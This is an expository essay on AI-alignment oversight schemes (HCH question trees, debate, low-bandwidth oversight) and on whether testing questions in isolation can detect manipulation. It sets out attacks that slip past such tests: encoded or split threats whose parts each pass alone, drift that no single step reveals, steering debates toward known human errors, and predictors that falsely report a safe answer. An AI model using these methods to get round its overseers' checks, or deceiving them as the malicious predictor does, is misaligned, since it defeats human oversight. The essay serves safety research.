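One defender of the tree argued that it would rarely encounter a dangerous question as long as the copies kept to ordinary human reasoning and avoided open-ended computer searches. People have written few texts that can overturn a reader's goals, the defender reasoned, so human thinking seems to be an inefficient way to find them. A critic replied that an adversary outside the tree could use a powerful AI system to run the open-ended search. The adversary could look for an innocuous-looking message that causes some node in the tree to write a dangerous question, even if none of the copies had run a dangerous search.

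The critic gave no example, but a coded message shows how it could work. Suppose the root question is "What does this say?", followed by a page of apparently random letters. A person tested on this question in isolation finds no pattern in fifteen minutes and answers that they don't know, so the question passes. A tree with thousands of copies of that person breaks the code, and one copy asks another whether the decoded page is true, passing on text that the attacker wrote to manipulate whoever reads it.

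The harmful text here is the decoded page, which existed before the tree ran but which the designer could not have read. An attack could also work without hiding a finished text. A question about economics might lead, by a route the attacker predicted, to a manipulative sub-question that nobody has written before. The attacker would have to forecast what a whole series of copies will write, which is presumably much harder than forecasting one person's reaction to one page.

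Taylor's weak search offers little protection against this, because it limits the influence of the predictors but not of a stranger who submits a carefully chosen root question. The defender replied that he had in mind a time when no AI-assisted adversary had access to the tree, and that he wanted it to withstand only what it might encounter during its own research. The critic's argument therefore counts against a tree that answers questions from the public, and much less against one that only a research group can use.

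### Conversion through the parent's next questions

The same defender thought short messages would be safer, because it is much harder to make a convincing case for a worldview in 280 characters than in a book. Another critic answered that the first 280 characters only have to get the parent, the node that reads the reply, to ask questions that continue the conversion. The critic agreed that converting someone in such small pieces would still be difficult, but found it "much less clear that it's implausible".

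In the plain tree, a node keeps all the replies to its sub-questions in view. Forty replies of 280 characters come to 11,200 characters, or about 2,000 words. Limiting the length of each message therefore limits the total a node reads only if the number of messages is also limited.

Each of the other thirty-nine replies comes from a fresh copy that doesn't know a conversion is under way and doesn't want to help it, so the parent's own questions have to keep the conversion going. Suppose the parent has to decide whether a city should build a dam, and the first reply says the cost estimate looks normal but suggests asking who paid for the estimate. The parent learns that a construction company did, then asks what people have accused the company of, what other studies it has funded, and which officials used to work for it. Every copy replies truthfully, but the parent has asked only for reasons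 to be suspicious, so after forty replies it returns a warning about the company instead of an answer about the dam.

None of these replies is harmful by itself. Somebody might plant the first before the tree runs, but the copies write the others only when the parent asks for them. Testing the first reply in isolation would show a person becoming curious and asking a sensible question. A context-dependent attack is a manipulation like this one, whose parts each pass an isolated test and do harm only in combination or in a particular place.

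An attacker who can send many messages can use a simpler method. Before each message, they draft ten things that an honest person might plausibly say, and send the one that will move the reader furthest towards a chosen conclusion. Each choice adds about 3.3 bits of influence (log₂ 10), so a hundred choices add about 330, even though an honest person could have written every message. A filter as skilled as the attacker could detect which way each message pushes the reader, but honest messages push readers too, so a single push is little evidence of an attack. Several pushes in the same direction would be grounds for suspicion, but the evidence may simply favour that conclusion.

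### The universal answer

In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the post where Christiano defined the tree, cousin_it raised the different possibility that the definition has more than one solution. This could happen because the definition describes the person's machine in terms of the machine itself.

Let T be a table that lists an answer to every possible question, and let F(T) be the table that results when the person answers every question while free to look things up in T. The ideal tree is a table that this procedure leaves unchanged:

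T = F(T).

Mathematicians call such a table a fixed point. cousin_it suspected that many exist and that some are weird. One might consist of a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Suppose U is such a text and the person always consults the machine at least once. Then the table that answers every question with U is a fixed point. Each copy returns U because its machine returned U, without any copy having composed it.

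A fixed point can be bad without any brainwashing. Suppose a person starts every task by asking the machine, "Is there anything I should know first?" When someone asks them that question, they ask the machine the same thing and pass on its reply. Any reply is then consistent with the definition, including "No" and "Yes, trust nobody".

Christiano agreed that the definition does not determine a single tree, even for a fully specified person, if the queries are not well-founded. Queries are well-founded if every chain of questions eventually reaches one that the person answers without help. He wrote that if there is a bad solution, "you need to do work to rule it out", and that he would not count on a method to find the right one by itself. Richard_Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that the person should ask the machine only questions that are smaller, in some well-ordered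 sense, than the one they are working on. Limiting the depth has a similar effect. The copies at the bottom answer alone, their answers determine what the copies above them write, and so on up to the root. This leaves only one solution, which can contain U only if some copy writes U.

cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation would lead to the right fixed point. This worry remains even if the finished tree has limited depth, because a predictor learns from people who have read its own earlier answers. Suppose it has come to predict U for every sub-question. On the rare occasion when the system consults the real person, they read U among the replies and return U, just as the predictor expected. The check that should have exposed the error confirms it instead. To avoid this, the designer could train the predictor on trees in which real people also write the sub-answers, at much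 greater expense.

Testing U in isolation would easily catch it, if anybody thought to try it, because the reader would return U whatever the question was. Testing the root question would not reveal U, because U arrives as a reply. Before the tree runs, U exists only in the sense that every possible string does, and there may be no string that has this effect. A critic who has written about the tree's long-run behaviour thought there was almost certainly no small set of replies that could make a person answer from the same set regardless of the question, and was more worried about weaker patterns.

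### Patterns that need no adversary

The critic borrowed the term "attractor" from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. In the tree, an attractor is a small set of texts where anyone who reads one writes another from the same set. For example, somebody who reads a very sad text may write a very sad question, which leads the next copy to write another.

The idea best fits questions on their way down the tree. If we follow only the first sub-question that each copy asks, before any replies come back, each text depends only on the one before it. One attractor is harmless and even necessary, because every chain has to end in a copy that asks nothing. Other attractors never end. For example, a person who thinks about antimalarial drugs whenever somebody mentions malaria vaccines, and about vaccines whenever somebody mentions the drugs, could keep spawning copies until the computer's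 resources ran out.

The final answer depends on the replies coming back up, and each copy that reads a reply also reads its own question and other replies. The critic therefore proposed a looser notion, the probable attractor, in which a text, once it enters, has a high probability of staying at each step. If the chance of staying is 99% at every level, a pattern that starts at the bottom of a tree twenty levels deep reaches the root about 82% of the time. A pattern that becomes less likely to break at each step can last forever. If its chance of breaking is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it has a 1/2 chance of never breaking.

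An attractor lasts because, when a text strays a little from the pattern, the person who reads it writes something closer to the pattern. A display of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on would be a poor attractor, since even a small copying mistake might spoil its effect. The critic expected the larger and more durable attractors to look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11".

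These might include ways of framing a problem, which readers adopt and pass on even though they would have thought about it differently if they had first heard it put another way. A copy might also pass on an argument for working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important to leave out. Moods, writing styles, seductive conspiracy theories and jokes so funny that the reader has to share them could spread in the same way. The critic considered most of these neither malicious nor automatically bad, but worried that they survive because they appeal to human weaknesses, not because they are well reasoned, so answers would get worse as they became dominant.

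In this account, attractors arise without an adversary searching for a weak point. The same critic argued that this makes them a better model of the tree's failures than specially constructed attacks, which matter little if no powerful attacker is looking for them. However, a change to the tree may remove an attractor fairly easily. The critic called the list of examples pure speculation and added that attractors matter only if the tree is deep compared with the time they take to form. The idea also explains very little if people have countless tiny attractors instead of a few large ones.

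Another forum participant doubted that this problem was specific to the tree. Human research also passes from one day to the next and from one researcher to another, so if a faithful imitation of it would end up in a strange attractor, the research itself presumably would too. The critic accepted that ordinary thinking probably has attractors, but pointed out that every node in the tree has the same psychology and that much less information passes between two nodes than a person carries over to the next day. A joke that one member of a research group can't resist may not appeal to a colleague, whereas in the tree every node would find it irresistible.

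### If a node is corrupted, some text corrupted it

Taylor's argument about fresh copies suggests a reply to these critics, although she did not spell it out. A node's answer depends on everything it has read, including its question and all the replies it has received. If the node gives a corrupted answer, a person who reads the same text in isolation should give one too, so the text fails an isolated test. The earliest corrupted node in the tree has read only text from outside the tree and from copies that were still thinking clearly. Corruption would therefore always begin with a text that a test could have caught.

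This works well for the universal answer and for the coded message, whose decoded page fails as soon as somebody tests it. It also helps with the dam, provided the tester uses the whole exchange as R and not one reply at a time. The parent still differs slightly from a person who reads the finished transcript. It chose each question and thought between replies, which may have committed it to its suspicions more deeply than reading the transcript would. Taylor's format removes this difference because each copy reads one text and acts once. But with a limit of 280 characters per text, the copies would have to pass on a summary instead of the full exchange, and each summary could bias the next.

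The reply shows that a failing text exists, but most of the texts in question appear only while the tree runs, so a designer who tests root questions in advance will never see them. The system could test every text just before a node reads it, but with a predictor this is the same as running the node, since both predict what the person would write. The test helps only if somebody examines the answer before passing it up, and that person has to read an answer that may itself be manipulative.

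Slow drift is even harder for the reply to handle, because the reply assumes that there is an earliest corrupted node. Suppose answers are rated for gloominess from 0 to 10, and each copy that reads an answer writes one that is a tenth of the way closer to 10. An answer rated 2 at the bottom of the tree becomes one rated about 9 after twenty levels. The largest single step is 0.8, so a test that flags any copy that moves the rating by more than one point will flag none of them. Testing the late answers doesn't help either, since a copy that reads an answer rated 9 writes one rated 9.1, which is a reasonable response to what it has read.

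A designer could detect this drift by giving one person the bottom reply and another the reply from just below the root, then comparing what they write about the same question. The comparison would show a gap of about six points, but testing either reply alone would not show that anything was wrong.

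## Whether a question that passes alone stays safe in the tree

Context-independence combines two claims. The first, which Taylor made, is that a question that is unsafe alone is also unsafe in most places in the tree. The second is that a question that is safe alone is also safe in the tree. A designer who wants to filter questions by testing them in isolation needs both, but neither Taylor nor Christiano made the second claim, and it doesn't follow from what they did say.

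### False alarms and misses

If Taylor's claim is true, a designer who rejects every question that fails an isolated test will have few false alarms, which are rejected questions that the tree could have handled. If the reverse claim is true, there will be few misses, which are questions that pass the test and then lead to corrupted answers.

Suppose a designer tests 1,000 questions and ten fail. Nine of the ten would have corrupted the tree, which fits Taylor's claim well. But 36 of the 990 that pass would also corrupt it, so the filter catches only nine of the 45 dangerous questions, or 20%. The reverse claim, that a question that passes alone is safe in the tree, still holds for 954 of the 990, or 96%. Because most questions are harmless, even a small share of dangerous questions among those that pass can outnumber the ones the filter catches.

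Knowing that a question is safe in most contexts is also a weak guarantee, because the same question may come up in a tree many times. "How much will this cost?" might appear at 5,000 nodes. If it is safe in 999 places out of 1,000, about five of them will return a corrupted answer, and one may be enough to spoil the result at the root.

Taylor wanted to protect the real person, so she only needed to argue that if the tree is safe, the person is too. A filter depends on the reverse claim, that a question safe for the person is also safe in the tree.

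Her description of the person as a function of the text supports both directions if the node reads exactly what the person read in the test. A text that leaves the person's judgement intact will also leave intact the judgement of any fresh copy that reads only that text. But in the plain tree, a node usually reads more than its question.

### How many inputs a node can have

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders counts both the question and the replies to sub-questions as a node's inputs, which greatly increases the number of cases a designer would have to test.

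Suppose every question and every reply is 20 bits long, so that each is one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible texts. Saunders's figures for typical English work out at about 2.6 bits per word, which makes a 20-bit text seven or eight words long. A node that reads a question and two replies can then receive

2²⁰ × 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶⁰

different inputs, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. That is about a trillion times the number of questions.

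Christiano estimated in *Universality and security amplification* that ten people, each writing a query every 30 seconds, would produce about two million in a year. If they could test queries at that pace, they would finish all the 20-bit questions in about six months, but the 2⁶⁰ combinations would take more than 500 billion years.

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and was not sure where in between attacks would start to appear. The 20-bit questions are well within the range he trusted, while the combinations fall in the range he was unsure about. These numbers are his intuitions about a careful reader, and he had no experiment to support them.

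Tests also have to cover everything the reader sees. Christiano defined an attack as "a sequence of messages" that makes an agent stop cooperating, so testing one message at a time can find only single-message attacks. If a question and two replies share a budget of 10⁸ inputs equally, each can take only about 460 forms (the cube root of 10⁸), which leaves room for three or four words.

2⁶⁰ is an upper limit, and most of those inputs would never occur. If the copies always asked the same sub-questions and got the same replies, each question would come with one pair of replies, and the designer would have only a million inputs to test. If each sub-question had two likely replies, there would be four pairs per question and about four million inputs, which would take the ten testers two years. The limit matters more when somebody outside the tree can influence the replies, for example by writing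 a document that the copies consult, because that person can look for the rare combination that does harm.

Real nodes would also read far more than 23 words. Ought describes a design in which each copy leaves notes for its successor, limited only by the time the copies have to write and read them. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for fifteen minutes reads 3,750 words. At 2.6 bits per word, that is nearly 10,000 bits, so the number of possible notes has about 3,000 digits.

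### A threat in two halves

Suppose a tree consists of copies of an engineer who advises a town council. The root question is "Should the bridge close for repairs this winter?" The engineer knows that the bridge has dangerous cracks, so she says yes when she is tested on the question in isolation.

In the plain tree, the copy at the root first asks what residents have written about the bridge. A second copy opens the latest letter in the council's file and replies, "Whoever closes the bridge will lose the person on the card." The root copy asks who is on the card. A third copy opens the envelope and replies with the name of the engineer's son. The root copy now sees the question, the threat and the name together, and answers that the bridge can stay open.

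Each part would have passed if tested alone. The engineer has seen plenty of angry letters, and the threat alone would not change her advice. Her son's name on a card would only puzzle her. The root question also passes, yet the node working on it gives a corrupted answer, so the reverse claim, that a question that passes alone stays safe in the tree, is false in this format.

In Taylor's format, each copy either answers or returns a pair of texts, so the same attack proceeds through a series of pairs. The copy that reads the root question returns Y, which asks what the latest letter says, and Z, which repeats the question about the bridge and ends with "The latest letter says:". The system adds the reply to Y to the end of Z and gives the result to a fresh copy. This copy returns another pair to find out who is on the card. Its Z repeats everything so far, and the system adds the name at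 the end. The last copy reads the complete text and answers that the bridge can stay open.

| Text that a copy reads | When it first exists | Isolated test |
|---|---|---|
| The question about the bridge | Before the run | Passes |
| The question about the letter, with the letter | After the first copy has acted | Passes |
| The question about the bridge, with the threat | After a copy has reported the letter | Passes |
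| The question about the card, with the card | After the next copy has acted | Passes |
| The question about the bridge, with the threat and the name | After a copy has reported the card | Fails |

The reverse claim now holds for every text in the table. The four that pass are harmless to the copies that read them, and the one that fails corrupts the copy that reads it. If the real engineer read the last text, she would also say that the bridge can stay open.

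But the designer has no fewer cases to test. If the question, the threat and the name are 20 bits each, the text that reaches the last copy is again one of 2⁶⁰ possible texts. That text also doesn't exist until the copies below have replied, so a designer who tested only the root question before the run would have found no problem in either format.

### Keeping the texts short enough to test

Taylor's format lets the designer limit everything a node reads. If no text may exceed 20 bits, including the appended reply, only about a million texts are possible at every level of the tree, and the designer can test them all in advance. The last copy might then read something like "Close cracked bridge? Letter threatens your son." That text fails when tested alone, so the designer could have found it before running the tree. A 20-bit limit on each message achieves much less in the plain tree, because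 the messages accumulate.

Such a short limit may leave the tree unable to do anything useful. Saunders points out that if a person can only receive texts from a finite set, someone could record the person's answer to each one and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Any reason to doubt that a tree of lookup tables could do a task is therefore also a reason to doubt that a tree of people with such short texts could do it. The table would also need a separate entry for every misspelling, whereas a person who spots a typing error can usually answer anyway.

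A tree can also go wrong when every text in it passes alone. In Christiano's example, a tree is used to decide how to act. The first question is "What does the user want?", and the answer is a representation of the user's values. The next question is "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocuous, and neither manipulates anyone. But the representation is only an approximation, and the second question gives the copy no reason to treat it as one. If the user wants to save money, the copy might recommend hiding their bank card and not telling them where it is, because they would take it back. Christiano later suggested a safer wording that presents the values as a best guess and asks what to do given that guess. The copy then has a reason to find out more and to let the user correct it.

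No copy in this example gives a corrupted answer, so neither question counts as unsafe, and even a perfect filter for unsafe questions would let both through. The objection that a tree can run an attacker's program in trivial steps, without corrupting any copy, describes an extreme case of this. Shorter texts make each copy easier to test, but they also bring the tree closer to this extreme, where testing the copies reveals very little about what the tree will do.

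### Tests that have to wait for the replies

If the texts are too long to test in advance, the system has to test them as they appear. Taylor's scheme in *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* suits this in one respect. It answers questions as they arrive, so it can treat the combined text about the bridge, the threat and the name as the next question.

However, it consults the person only when the credible predictors disagree. If they all correctly predict that the frightened engineer would keep the bridge open, the system returns that answer without asking her. The scheme is designed to detect prediction errors, and this answer contains none.

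A test for corruption would have to assess the answer itself. It could, for example, run the last copy again with parts of the context removed. With both the threat and the name in the context, the predicted engineer says that the bridge can stay open. With only the name removed, she says that it must close, although the name has no bearing on the cracks. This difference would be a good reason for somebody to check the answer before it is passed on.

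With two replies, a predictor can easily compare all four versions. Forty replies give 2⁴⁰ versions, or about a trillion, though leaving out one reply at a time takes only forty extra runs. This shortcut can fail if the attacker plants the threat twice, because removing either copy leaves the other in place. Honest replies also change people's answers, as they should. An honest reply that the cracks have doubled in length will affect the engineer's advice as much as the threat does, so somebody still has to decide which changes are reasonable.

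### Right about each answer and wrong about the pair

Taylor's example of two answers that always add up to 1 is about prediction rather than corruption, but part of it applies here. A predictor can give two answers that nobody can fault individually and still get their sum wrong half the time.

Knowing how each piece behaves alone is not enough to know how the pieces behave together. Suppose the threat appears among the replies in half the runs of the bridge tree, and so does the name. If they are independent, both appear in a quarter of the runs. If one appears only when the other is absent, they never appear together. If they always appear together, the last copy reads the dangerous combination in half the runs. A designer who checked only how often each reply appears would see the same figures in all three cases.

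In general, if the threat appears in a share *p* of runs and the name in a share *q*, the share of runs with both lies somewhere between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

The gap matters most when both parts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of runs, they will appear together in one run out of 10,000. But someone who put both in the same envelope could make them appear together in one run out of 100. A designer who assumed independence would then underestimate the danger by a factor of 100.

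In Taylor's example, the error comes from the predictor's lack of information and would disappear if the real person answered both questions. In the bridge example, even a perfect predictor would not remove the error, because the real engineer would react the same way as her copies. Manipulation therefore remains a problem even after the designer has solved the problem Taylor described.

In both cases, the obvious remedy is to test the parts together, and the drawback is the number of combinations. A thousand replies form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Testing only small groups would also miss a manipulation spread over forty replies.

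### Warnings and source labels

Context can also make a text less dangerous, which creates exceptions to Taylor's claim. Suppose the last copy's text begins by saying that the police have arrested the writer of the letter and that the engineer's son is safe at home. She then reads the same threat and the same name, and says that the bridge must close. The threat and the name would have failed a test without that introduction, so rejecting them would have been a false alarm.

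A label showing where a text comes from could have a similar effect. An eloquent case for leaving the bridge open might persuade a reader who thinks an independent expert wrote it, but lose most of its persuasiveness once a label shows that it came from a haulage company that uses the bridge every day.

The fresh-copy argument doesn't exclude such cases, since a threat with a warning in front of it is a different text from the threat alone. Such cases may be common in a tree whose designer tells every copy to label its sources and warn the next reader about anything suspicious. But some dangers would remain whatever the warning said. If the engineer believes the threat in a letter is real, telling her that the letter is an attempt to frighten her will not reassure her.

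Who writes the warning also matters. In Taylor's format, a copy writes Z before it knows the answer to Y, so it can only warn in general terms that the reply may be manipulative. A specific warning has to come from the copy that answers Y, which has just read the dangerous material. If the material has corrupted that copy, it may recommend the text to the next reader instead. A tree that divides the text among several readers, as in meta-execution, is more likely to produce a warning from a reader who hasn't been corrupted.

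Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by warning every copy at the start. When Christiano estimated how many queries would be safe, he had in mind a careful reader, such as an AI researcher, whom the designers had already warned about every problem they could foresee. He expected that if a search found an attack, the designers could strengthen the reader against it.

The isolated test then has to use a person with the same briefing as the copies. If only the person in the test has been briefed, a text may pass and still corrupt the copies. The test will reject texts the copies could have handled if only they have been briefed. Earlier results may also no longer apply when the briefing changes, because they came from a reader who knew less.

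Labels and warnings can also do harm. The engineer can ignore the threat if it seems to come from a crank, but a note saying that the police consider the writer dangerous might frighten her into changing her advice, even if the note is true.

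## Whether isolated tests can find rare or deliberately chosen questions

Even if context-independence holds in full, so that a question is unsafe in the tree exactly when it is unsafe alone, the designer still has to find the unsafe questions. Someone or something must read each candidate question, the designer must be able to tell corrupted answers from honest ones, and the results must support a conclusion about all the untested questions.

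### Who reads the question

The most faithful tester is the person whose copies fill the tree, since their reaction is the one that matters. But people read slowly and can't forget what they have read. A copy that meets a manipulative text answers one question and stops, whereas the real person goes on to the next test. If a text convinces them in the morning to help its author, they may approve everything the author sends for the rest of the day, and the designer will see only passes in the records. The designer would have to check the tester as well as the questions, perhaps by including routine questions with known answers, and if the tester failed a check, discard every result since the last one they passed.

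Testing a text on a panel of other people spares that one person. If the text corrupts 30% of readers, a panel of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one of them, and one strange answer among nine ordinary ones is easy to notice. But a panel can miss a weakness that only the person has. For example, a card with the name of the engineer's son on it means nothing to ten strangers. A panel can also miss a text that corrupts everybody, because all ten will agree.

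In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano suggested having red teams (people whose job is to break the system) search for attacks, and mixing their tests with the ordinary collection of training data. One run of the process that generates queries can produce many samples, and the reader needs to see only the candidate attacks. He suspected that even a little of this selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling.

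A predictor costs much less to use than a person, and the designer can reset it after every question so that each test starts from the same state. But an accurate predictor has the same weaknesses as the person, so the designer can't also rely on it to judge the answers, which may themselves be manipulative.

Taylor's premise that some predictors may be evil makes this worse. A malicious predictor can let an unsafe text through by falsely predicting a calm, sensible answer, and no one will discover this unless the real person reads the same text. Comparing several predictors helps only if they don't all fail together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do alignment research, argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. Ten predictors built from the same model may therefore be little better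 than one at finding unsafe questions.

### Recognising a corrupted answer

Some corruption is obvious, as when the engineer said yesterday that the cracks were dangerous and says today that the bridge can stay open. But for many questions, nobody knows the right answer. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked how an experiment could measure people's error rate on such questions. The reply was that a team with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce a better answer to compare with. This comparison gives some idea of the error rate if the experiment's designers also know which questions people will face, but that is hard to know.

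A change of mind doesn't prove corruption, and a person with sound judgement can give a bizarre answer. In one contrived example, a person is asked for the capital of France but knows that writing "42" will save the world and writing anything else will doom it. They write "42", and a tester with an answer key would wrongly call them corrupted. But someone whom a text has converted to a cause has good reason to keep answering "Paris" until a question matters to the cause.

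### What a run of clean tests proves

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report that an operation has never gone wrong. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/*n* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

The same rule applies to questions drawn at random. If a share *p* of them is unsafe and the tester always notices, the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is

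(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The probability that *n* tests all come back clean falls to 5% when the fraction of unsafe questions, *p*, is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with 0.3% of questions being unsafe, or 3,000 questions in a tree of a million.

For that tree to have less than a 1% chance of containing an unsafe question, fewer than about one in 100 million questions can be unsafe. Showing this takes 300 million clean tests. The table assumes that the tree's million questions are drawn independently from the same source as the test questions, and that one tester reads a question a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

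| Clean tests | Upper limit on the unsafe share | Chance of at least one in a million questions, at that limit | Time for one tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | About two working days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 63% | 25 years |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3% | About 830 years |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 2,500 years |

The 63% shows how quickly small risks add up. If each of a million nodes independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the chance that at least one fails is

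1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a tester misses half the corrupted answers, every limit in the table doubles, and the designer needs 600 million clean tests instead of 300 million.

Red teams could reduce the number of tests needed. If they find attacks 100 times as often as random sampling does, three million of their tests are equivalent to 300 million random ones. Christiano only suspected that the factor was between ten and a thousand, a range that puts the number of selected tests between 300,000 and 30 million. The designer would have to know the true factor to claim any particular limit.

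Testers can also reduce the number of tests they need by measuring more in each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour in a language model, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the set of queries grows, so a 1,000-query test can support a forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries.

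A designer could do the same with a predictor that gives probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-100,000 chance of corrupting the reader, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the risk keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1% chance. The designer could forecast this before any test had produced a corrupted answer. The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* were imperfect, partly because they can depend on which queries are in the test set. They also give no protection if the questions in use come from a different source than the test questions.

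### When somebody chooses the questions

Winkler, Smith and Fryback state the 3/*n* rule for independent trials in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Questions in a tree may not be independent, even without an adversary. Suppose one question in a million is unsafe, and a tree's million nodes ask only 1,000 different questions, each a thousand times. The chance of meeting an unsafe question is then 0.1%, compared with 63% if all million questions were independent. But if an unsafe question does appear, all thousand copies of it fail together.

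An adversary who chooses the questions breaks the condition. Suppose that one text in a trillion is unsafe. In 300 million random tests, the designer has a 0.03% chance of finding such a text, and will probably conclude, correctly, that fewer than one text in 100 million is unsafe. But if an attacker has found an unsafe text and sends it, the tree is certain to receive an unsafe question, however rare such questions are. An attacker with a good predictor of the person can find one by the designer's method, testing many texts and keeping the failures.

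UK AISI describe the same difficulty in debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person settles the small questions that their argument depends on. Testing people on the questions they normally receive gives little support for the bound ε that a designer might assume on the share of trained debaters' questions the person gets wrong. If people get one ordinary question in 10,000 wrong, debaters who benefit from mistakes may steer nearly every debate towards that question.

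The designers can at least run the trained debaters and see which questions they raise. They can test a question tree similarly, by sampling the sub-questions it produces. But the results apply only to the system tested. Retrained debaters may raise different questions, on which people make different mistakes.

UK AISI's partial remedy is to assume that the errors lie wherever they do the most harm. Alice, one of the debaters, defends a statement. Bob attacks it, and may rewrite the person's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds without those answers.

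A commenter worried that this might make it nearly impossible for Alice to win, because the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all questions. For example, fewer than one in a million of the questions that engineers answer may concern a particular bridge. If Bob can rewrite one answer in a million, he can rewrite every answer about the bridge, and Alice can't prove anything about it. One suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This sets the level of protection by how much the system can tolerate while still doing useful work, which may be less than safety requires.

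ARC, an alignment research organisation, tries never to assume that an object will behave on unseen inputs as it did on the inputs people have seen. Under this rule, for instance, a low error on 100 random inputs doesn't justify a claim about the average error. Applying the rule to a question tree would mean either explaining how the reader's internal workings determine their reaction to any text, which nobody can do for a human, or testing the reader on every text.

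### Leaving no message untested

William Saunders's low-bandwidth oversight is meant to leave no text unseen. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, he contrasts two kinds of overseer, his word for the person at a node. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and may read as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set, but can pass on other material without reading it, as in meta-execution.

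The purpose is to keep an attack that has corrupted one copy from spreading to others. If the set of messages is small enough, the designers can check the overseer's reaction to each one before the tree runs.

A 20-bit limit allows about a million messages. A single tester reading one a minute would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine working years, to read them all. Any message an attacker chose would then be one the tester had already read. The 300 million random tests of ordinary questions would take nearly 300 times as long and still give no protection against a deliberately chosen question.

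One reading per message may not be enough, because people don't always answer the same text in the same way. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean readings bring the upper limit for a single message down to 1%. Reading every 20-bit message 300 times would take about 2,600 working years, so in practice a predictor would have to do it. Each extra bit doubles the work, so at 30 bits, or about a dozen words, even one reading of every message would take nearly 9,000 years.

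Saunders equated Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs with 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a rough greyscale picture. The overseer has to do all their work with inputs no larger than that, and Saunders lists several problems that the designers would have to solve before they could use the method.

The designers would need ways to divide tasks into tiny pieces that still add up to competent and corrigible behaviour, and a more precise definition of corrigibility to tell whether a given division has it. Philosophical questions are especially difficult. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a summary of a hard decision and use their judgment, even without a theory of how to decide. Someone who sees only a dozen words can't, so the designers would have to work out in advance an explicit procedure for settling such questions.

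Saunders concluded that "AI learns to reason from humans" no longer accurately describes the method. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from the result. In one version, a team of safety researchers writes out 100 million queries, with instructions for answering each one. A critic objected that this again relies on researchers to foresee every important problem. Learning from people had appealed to some supporters because it seemed to avoid that.

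Christiano thought that small pieces could still accomplish a lot together. He tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears with a simpler one about lines and angles, and so on until the judge looks at a single pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter replied that faces raise the same problem as translation, because people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how, which leaves the honest debater with no simpler claim to make.

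Commenters on Saunders's post also discussed having a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth one. If an attack has corrupted the first tree, that tree might hide the same attack in its design, which would then corrupt the people who check it. One answer was that a fairly small tree might be enough to produce the design. If each node has a corruption risk of 10⁻¹⁸, a tree of 10¹⁵ nodes has a 0.1% chance of containing a corrupted node, while a tree of 10²⁰ nodes is practically certain to contain one. A smaller tree is therefore safer against accidents, but an attacker needs to reach only one node in a tree of either size.

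Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after working through these problems, but he was still somewhat optimistic that further research would show whether they can be solved.

### Refusing whole topics

The defender of the tree who expected ordinary human reasoning to encounter few dangerous texts wanted to combine short messages with a different kind of protection. He worried about adversarial questions, which change a researcher's goals so much that the researcher stops answering in good faith. A copy of the researcher changed in this way might then manipulate the copies above it.

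He thought ideological arguments were a manageable danger. Texts have converted people in the past, but the known examples tend to be as long as a manifesto. Designers can also choose a level-headed person and warn them to be on guard.

Credible threats worried him more. Suppose a copy uses a theorem-proving program to check a model of the world for unforeseen consequences. The program returns a valid proof that somebody will simulate many versions of the copy and torture them forever unless the copy obeys certain instructions. A calm and careful researcher might look for a mistake, find none, and obey. Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, so they must be rare among the ideas people have explored, but a powerful tree explores many more ideas than people have.

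He also thought it plausible that some short, meaningless texts could change a reader's goals, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. The brain did not evolve to be secure against every input, and people have read only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Letters and spaces alone allow about 10⁴⁰⁰ messages of 280 characters, so testing could never rule out such texts.

His main remedy was a set of rules for the person who produces the training data. That person would never run an open-ended search over possible computations, and might also refuse questions about politics and decision theory, the study of rational choice to which the torture threat belongs. The predictor would learn these refusals from the data. A second set of copies could also read the work of the first and cut off any that seem corrupted, which would roughly double the computation. Saunders suggested to him that,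 before a node reads a question, AI debaters might argue about whether it is too manipulative.

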